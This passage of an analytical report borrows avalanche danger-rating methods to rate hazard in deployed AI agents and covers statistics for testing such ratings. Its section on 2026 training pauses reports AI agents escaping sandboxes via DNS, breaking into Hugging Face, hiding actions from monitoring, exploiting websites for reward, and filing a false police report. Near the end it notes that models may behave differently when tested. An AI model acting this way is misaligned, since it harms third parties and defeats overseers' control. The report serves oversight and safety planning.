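Bajaj provides no evidence for the 50%, 80% and 100% bands, such as a test showing that systems above 80% are more likely to cause serious harm in the following week. The budgets have a loose basis in regulation. Bajaj describes the strictest one as consistent with Basel banking rules on model risk, but cites DORA, the EU law on digital resilience.

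The method has other weaknesses as a warning system. It counts only observed failures, so poor monitoring makes a system look safer. It can also overstate the hazard early in a period, since one critical failure in the credit system's first 1,000 requests would use 300% of the budget to date. Later in the month, a burst of failures could use most of the budget before anyone reads the report. Also tracking the share of the budget used in the past hour would help catch such bursts sooner.

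Bajaj's most useful advice may be to set the budget before choosing a model, with legal, compliance, product and engineering staff all involved. They then have to agree on an acceptable number of failures before they have a favourite product to defend.

### When to lower a rating

Elapsed time is weak evidence that a hazard has fallen, because nobody knows how quickly AI failures decline after a trigger. A repair is better evidence if it removes the cause and reaches every running copy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers fixed the root cause in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version then, so software that used the released version remained vulnerable.

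OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the danger of resuming after a partial repair. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had found ways to reach the internet and were sharing them on an improvised message board. By July 4 their activity had caused an outage in an internal system. According to OpenAI, the security team blocked one known route to higher permissions, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. The evaluations then resumed, although the repair had dealt only with particular routes and not with the agents' readiness to look for others. Later that month, in the attack that METR reported, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

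Successful operation under comparable load is the most direct evidence, but it accumulates slowly. To show that the weekly chance of an event after a storm is below 10%, the insurer would need about 28 comparable weeks without an event, because a 10% weekly chance would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). Individual claims provide evidence much faster. If staff find no errors in 300 randomly chosen storm claims, the error rate is probably below 1%. A shared fault could still affect many claims at once, so the insurer should also replay the conditions that caused concern.

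A reasonable rule would be to lower the level only when engineers have confirmed the repair on every copy and the system has passed a test under comparable load. If the cause is still unknown, the operator could lower the level one step at a time and keep the restrictions in place until each step has produced enough evidence.

### Training pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after agents acted without permission. Both cases involved training and testing, not products in public use, but they show how developers decide to stop and restart work.

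| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and signs of greater hacking ability in a new model | A training agent reached an outside chatbot | Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests |
| Main action | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run on hold | Pause of work with tools on the most capable models | Pause of higher-risk training and external cyber tests |
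| Basis for restart | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Tests, repairs and better monitoring | New safeguards |
| Restart | Smaller runs first | October 1, without internet access | External tests after about a month |

**OpenAI's August pause.** Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that let them execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

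Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the changes, which was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI resumed smaller training runs and evaluations first. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI said it would validate safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run.

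Starting with smaller runs was sensible because they could produce evidence at lower risk. But OpenAI's condition didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met it.

In September, OpenAI paused tool-enabled work on its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. The agent was supposed to have no internet access, but it got through using DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. After the July attack, OpenAI had reduced its models' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI later had AI agents look for weaknesses, they found flaws in almost every service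 that provided limited access.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The test agents had found ways onto the internet, but OpenAI said there were none that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". OpenAI resumed training without internet access and intends to keep that restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate.

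The restriction lowers the hazard by limiting what a training agent can do, as long as the barrier holds. It doesn't remove the agent's tendency to look for ways around the barrier.

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause to unauthorized actions that agents took on the internet from test environments. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic also added software that blocks suspicious actions in real time and hands control to a person. *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic resumed external cyber tests of unreleased models about a month after pausing them.

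The resumption was only partial. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. A review that began in July found that agents had exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. Anthropic thinks its training environments may have led models to believe that finding loopholes would earn a reward. It will restore access when it is confident it can control and track what the agents do.

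No formal hazard level seems to have governed any of these decisions. The "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's August case comes closest, but it describes what a model can do, not how likely or large failures are under current conditions. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some training even though it had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

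The developers also decided when to restart, even though they had something to lose by waiting. OpenAI restarted on October 1 and announced it on October 23. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified the fixes.

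## Testing a rating, and where borrowed methods fail for AI

An operator that restricts its agents based on a hazard level needs to know how far to trust that level. It can test whether different people assign the same level to the same conditions, whether failures become more frequent or larger as the level rises, and whether people make better decisions when they use the rating. A rating can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, staff who rate every week level 2 agree perfectly, but their rating gives no information about which weeks are more hazardous. A rating can also track failures closely without improving decisions, if nobody acts on it.

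### Whether raters agree

To test agreement, two or more people rate the same deployment without consulting each other. The share of identical answers can mislead because raters can agree by chance. If two raters each pick level 2 in 90% of weeks and level 3 in the rest, at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. MIT's two reviewers reached 0.31 when they rated past AI incidents.

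Avalanche researchers have studied agreement on the matrix's inputs as well as on the final level. *Unreliability in expert estimates of factors determining avalanche danger*, a 2024 conference paper led by Frank Techel, considers two forecasters who assess identical conditions and differ by one class on one factor in half of all cases, but otherwise agree. The matrix would give them different danger levels in about 21% of all cases, so a one-class disagreement changes the level roughly two times in five. Müller and colleagues list the paper's remedies: better data, more training, classes no finer than the data can support, and combining several forecasters' separate estimates. Switzerland already does the last of these, with two to four forecasters each drafting a full forecast before any discussion.

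The second part of *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Techel, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels that 26 European services published over three winters with the main level the matrix gives for the inputs the forecaster had recorded. For dry snow, the median service departed from the matrix in 4% of cases, but the services in Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland did so in 36% to 39%.

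The 4% measures compliance with the matrix, not accuracy. A forecaster who already has level 3 in mind can choose inputs that produce it, and Techel and colleagues cannot tell how often this happens. Their results for wet and gliding snow show how much the inputs can vary even when the level matches the matrix. Bavarian forecasters rated stability "very poor" in 92% of these cases, while a few services never used that class, even though such avalanches typically release naturally. Bavaria still matched the matrix 99% of the time, partly because its forecasters recorded smaller avalanches. At level 1, they chose size 1 in 93% of cases, compared with 13% in Tyrol.

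Switzerland provides more independent evidence, because its forecasters set danger levels without the matrix. When stability is poor in some places and avalanches are size 2, the matrix gives level 2, with level 3 as an alternative. Swiss forecasters chose level 3 in 57% of 964 such cases, while three services in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino chose it in 25% of 282. Both groups chose level 3 more often when stability leaned towards "very poor" or frequency towards "many", so they seem to judge conditions similarly but use different thresholds for level 3.

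AI raters could likewise mark whether a case is near the top or bottom of its category. When they depart from a suggested level, they should record why, as Techel and colleagues recommend, so that a later reviewer can tell a considered exception from a careless one.

### What likelihood words mean to forecasters

People can agree on a word and still disagree about the probability behind it. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed 19 of Scotland's 24 active forecasters and several hundred people who use their forecasts. They asked how likely one person would be to trigger an avalanche when crossing a large, steep slope at each level:

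| Danger level | Forecasters' mean answer | Users' mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Low | 3% | 9% |
| 2 Moderate | 17% | 24% |
| 3 Considerable | 42% | 46% |
| 4 High | 64% | 66% |
| 5 Very high | 82% | 84% |

An earlier estimate put the chance at level 3 at no more than about 1%, so the forecasters' mean was about 40 times too high. The survey's sliding scale accepted only whole numbers, which ruled out answers such as 0.1%, but most answers were nowhere near the bottom of the scale.

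European services also intend the danger to rise ever more steeply from level to level, but only 4 of the 19 forecasters gave answers that rose this way. The forecasters' average answer rose almost sixfold from level 1 to level 2, but by less than a third from level 4 to level 5. When Ebert and colleagues asked how many slopes in 100 certain words implied, the forecasters' mean answers were 23 for "possible", 48 for "likely" and 72 for "very likely", though individual answers varied widely.

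Thumlert, Stefan and Langeland (2024), in *Assessing and Communicating Likelihood and Probability of Snow Avalanches*, propose attaching numbers to the words forecasters use for likelihood. "Likely" would mean that 50 to 75 of every 100 *start zones*, the places where an avalanche can begin, will release during the forecast period. If wind slabs exist in 16 start zones, a forecaster who calls avalanches "likely" expects 8 to 12 of those zones to release.

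Defining likelihood as an expected frequency makes a forecast testable. The conceptual model instead defines likelihood as the chance of an avalanche somewhere in the area, so a single avalanche in a whole mountain range could make a forecast of "almost certain" count as correct. Thumlert and colleagues think most experienced forecasters would call that forecast wrong, because they would have expected many avalanches. An AI operator could also define likelihood as a frequency, for example "5 to 50 of every 100 deployments that have this weakness will fail this week".

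### Whether failures rise with the level

Accident studies provide some evidence that higher avalanche danger levels bring more harm. Winkler and colleagues (2021), cited by Ebert and colleagues, combined GPS and accident data from Switzerland and found that a skier's personal risk rose about fourfold from level 1 to level 2, and fourfold again from level 2 to level 3. Earlier studies had found two- or threefold increases per level.

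Such studies require a count of how many people were out. If a quarter as many people skied at level 3 as at level 2, both levels would have the same number of accidents, even though each skier's risk was four times as high at level 3. The measured risk also depends partly on what skiers do, and cautious skiers presumably choose gentler slopes at higher levels. Jamieson and colleagues (2009) calculated that the chance of triggering an avalanche rises about tenfold per level. Caution could explain part of the gap between tenfold and fourfold, but the methods differ too much to be sure.

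Because nobody can measure the danger level directly, Techel and colleagues consider formal validation of the matrix impossible. Other researchers look for measurable signs of each level. *Avalanche danger level characteristics from field observations of snow instability* (2021) uses 589 observations by experienced researchers and forecasters, mostly near Davos. Services also ask trained observers to estimate the danger where they are. In *On using local avalanche danger level estimates for regional forecast verification* (2017), Techel and Schweizer warn that these estimates are subjective and describe local conditions rather than the region.

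An AI operator can often count failures directly, but it still has to divide them by the time spent at each level. Suppose the insurer with 400 claims agents has 5 storm weeks and 47 quiet weeks a year, with a 20% chance of an event in a storm week and 2% in a quiet one. It should expect 1 event a year in storm weeks and 0.94 in quiet weeks. The counts are nearly equal, although an event is ten times more likely in a storm week. The insurer has a 33% chance of seeing no event in any of the 5 storm weeks (0.8⁵), so one year of records is not enough to test the rating. Individual wrongful payments are more common than events, so comparing their rates in storm and quiet weeks would give an answer sooner.

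### A readiness score tested on constructed traps

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tests whether a score called the ProofAgent Index predicts which AI agents will fail. The index is the geometric mean of four ratings from 0 to 100: the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. Because the mean is geometric, one very low rating pulls the score down sharply. A serious defect also caps the score at 64, just below the threshold for release with caveats.

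Bousetouane built 12 agents by combining three language models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and two set-ups, one with deliberately weak instructions and guardrails and one with fuller ones. Each agent faced 25 turns of adversarial traps, which determined its score, and then an exam of 10 turns with different traps:

| Rating | Agents | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6 | 6 |
| Ready with caveats | 3 | 2 |
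| Ready | 3 | 0 |

The main result is an AUC of 0.98. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing agent scored lower than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half. There are 8 × 4 = 32 ways to pair a failing agent with a passing one. The failing agent scored lower in 31 of these pairs and tied in the other, so the AUC is 31.5 ÷ 32 = 0.98.

That ordering is good, but it covers very few agents, and they were not very independent. All six blocked agents had the weak set-up, and the healthcare and finance versions of each agent mostly got similar scores. An AUC also doesn't give the chance of failure at any particular score. Two agents scored 80, and one passed while the other failed.

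The paper's table undermines its argument for combining four ratings. Every failing agent scored 52.04 or less for behaviour, and every passing agent scored 96 or more. Behaviour alone separates the two groups perfectly (an AUC of 1), but Bousetouane reports 0.80. The cap also made no difference, because all the blocked agents were already below 64. Compliance and control may matter in real deployments, but these 12 agents provide no evidence of that.

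The outcomes did not come from real deployments. The same software supplied the traps for both the score and the exam, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which shares its name with the software. A larger run of 10,000 turns also used traps, and the paper rightly warns against treating the run's 41.79% defect rate as a rate for ordinary use. The run is more useful as evidence that conditions matter, because the mid-sized model's defect rate was 49.79% under the weak set-up and 0.54% under the fuller one.

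### Why clustered trials give less evidence

The 10,000 turns came from 1,000 sessions, and turns in the same session can share a misunderstanding or a faulty tool, so they give less evidence than 10,000 independent turns would.

If the refund agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1% (3 divided by the number of runs).

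Now suppose the runs come from 30 episodes of 100 runs each. Within an episode, the agent has the same conversation history and the same state of its tools. If *n* is the total number of runs, *m* the number per episode and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same episode, then:

Effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent runs (3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5)). The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5%, fifty times what it would be if all 3,000 runs were independent.

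| Arrangement of the 3,000 runs | Correlation | Effective runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 episodes of 100 | 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 episodes of 100 | 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 30 episodes of 100 | 1 | 30 | 10% |
| 300 episodes of 10 | 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |

Longer episodes add little information. At a correlation of 0.5, 30 episodes of 1,000 runs each count as 60 effective runs, which is one more than before for ten times the work. The retailer should instead use its testing budget on more episodes with different customers, products and tool states.

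The calculation is approximate because the formula describes how clustering affects the precision of an average, and it is less exact for a test with no failures. With no failures to compare, the retailer also can't estimate the correlation from the test, and has to assume a value or borrow one from more common errors, such as misread order numbers.

Avalanche records have the same problem. Norway supplied 10,316 dry-snow cases from 543 days, about 19 a day, because Techel and colleagues could not merge identical entries from different parts of the country. They calculated percentages for each service and then averaged them, so Norway's large count did not dominate the result.

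### When precautions hide the failures

A high rating leads to precautions, and the failures they prevent don't appear in the record. Suppose the insurer adds a review after storms that prevents nine out of ten events. The chance of an event in a storm week falls from 20% to 2%, the same as in a quiet week. An auditor who compared storm weeks with quiet weeks would conclude that the rating was worthless. If the insurer then dropped the review to save money, the chance would return to 20%.

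*A field method for avalanche danger-level verification* addresses a related problem. Avalanches can be rare or absent even when the danger is considerable, so counting them is a poor check on the forecast, and observers have to examine the stability of the snow. There are several ways to do something similar for AI:

- Reviewers can log every wrongful payment they stop. The log depends on how alert they are, so the insurer should plant some known errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors.
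- Engineers can replay the week's claims on a copy of the system with the extra review switched off and payments disabled.
- A small random sample of payments can skip the review, provided the largest possible loss is acceptable. If 1,000 payments under $100 go through unreviewed and a later audit finds 30 wrong, the error rate without review is about 3%. This method would be indefensible for decisions about urgent medical care.
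- The insurer can record when each precaution took effect, so that a later analyst can compare the failures with the number expected under those precautions.

People who judge afterwards whether conditions were hazardous should not know the rating. Otherwise they may call a week dangerous because it was rated level 5.

### Whether the rating improves decisions

Müller and colleagues cite studies in which people used danger levels when planning trips and deciding whether to ski a slope. In Ebert and colleagues' survey, 60 of 658 forecast users said they looked only at the level. These findings show that people use the ratings, but testing whether the ratings improve decisions requires a comparison with what people would have done without them.

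With the earlier figures, cutting payment limits costs the insurer $60,000 a week and avoids an expected loss of $720,000 in a storm week but only $1,440 in a quiet one. Over the year of 5 storm weeks and 47 quiet ones:

| Policy | Expected saving after costs |
|---|---|
| Never cut the limits | $0 |
| Cut them every week | $0.55 million |
| Cut them whenever the rating is level 5 | $3.3 million |

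If the rating reaches level 5 only after storms, a manager without it could also save $3.3 million by cutting the limits after every storm. The rating is worth its cost only if it beats that rule, for example by warning of an unusual trigger or identifying storms that need no action. The insurer could test this by giving managers the facts of past weeks, adding the rating for a randomly chosen half of them, and comparing the losses and costs that would have followed from their decisions.

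### Where AI differs from snow

Snow forecasters can apply what they learned twenty winters ago because the physics of snow stays the same, but an AI operator may replace its model several times a year. Even without a new model, the change in set-up in Bousetouane's test altered the defect rate about ninetyfold, so an old failure record could be badly wrong. This mainly affects estimates of long-run background rates. The operator can still name the version and period, search for triggers and measure load. It can also keep its records on parts that have not changed, such as how often the payment service slows down, and repeat the same replays on each new version to re-estimate how likely failure is given the trigger.

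Unlike snow, attackers can respond to a forecast. If the retailer announced that its hazard level was high because reviewers were overloaded, fraudsters would know when to submit false claims. The staff who must act need the full rating, but outsiders may need only a general warning. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to people who change their methods after each success. One response is to rate what would happen if an attack occurred, without estimating its chance. Estimates of the possible loss remain reliable, because a tested $50,000 cap limits it whatever story a fraudster invents.

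Deploying an AI system adds load, and so do many precautions, whereas an avalanche forecast adds no snow to the mountain. If reviewers are already close to capacity, a rule that sends them more cases when the hazard reaches level 4 could raise it to level 5. The operator can allow for this by including the planned precautions and the extra work they create in the rating, just as avalanche forecasters include expected snowfall.

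Severe failures are too rare for an operator to check the top level of a scale. Avalanche services have the same problem, and the 26 services issued level 5 only once in three winters. To show with 95% confidence that an AI disaster has less than a 1% weekly chance, an operator would need about 300 independent weeks without one, or nearly six years with an unchanged system. The operator can still test the lower levels and the individual safeguards, and label the top level as judgement, much as the European matrix leaves some rarely used cells uncoloured. Minor failures are a guide to severe ones only if the same weakness causes both. Operators could also pool their records, but they would first need to agree on definitions, which the European services' disagreement over wet snow suggests would be difficult.

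A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which could make every replay and stress test too reassuring. An operator can look for this by comparing the rates of common errors in tests and in live work. If the refund agent is wrong on 1% of test claims but 3% of randomly audited live ones, its tests probably understate the rate of rare failures too, by an unknown factor. Tests made from real records are harder to recognize, and audits of live work avoid most of the problem. The most robust steps, such as measuring how many cases reviewers can handle or checking that the payment software enforces the cap, don't depend on the model's behaviour at all.
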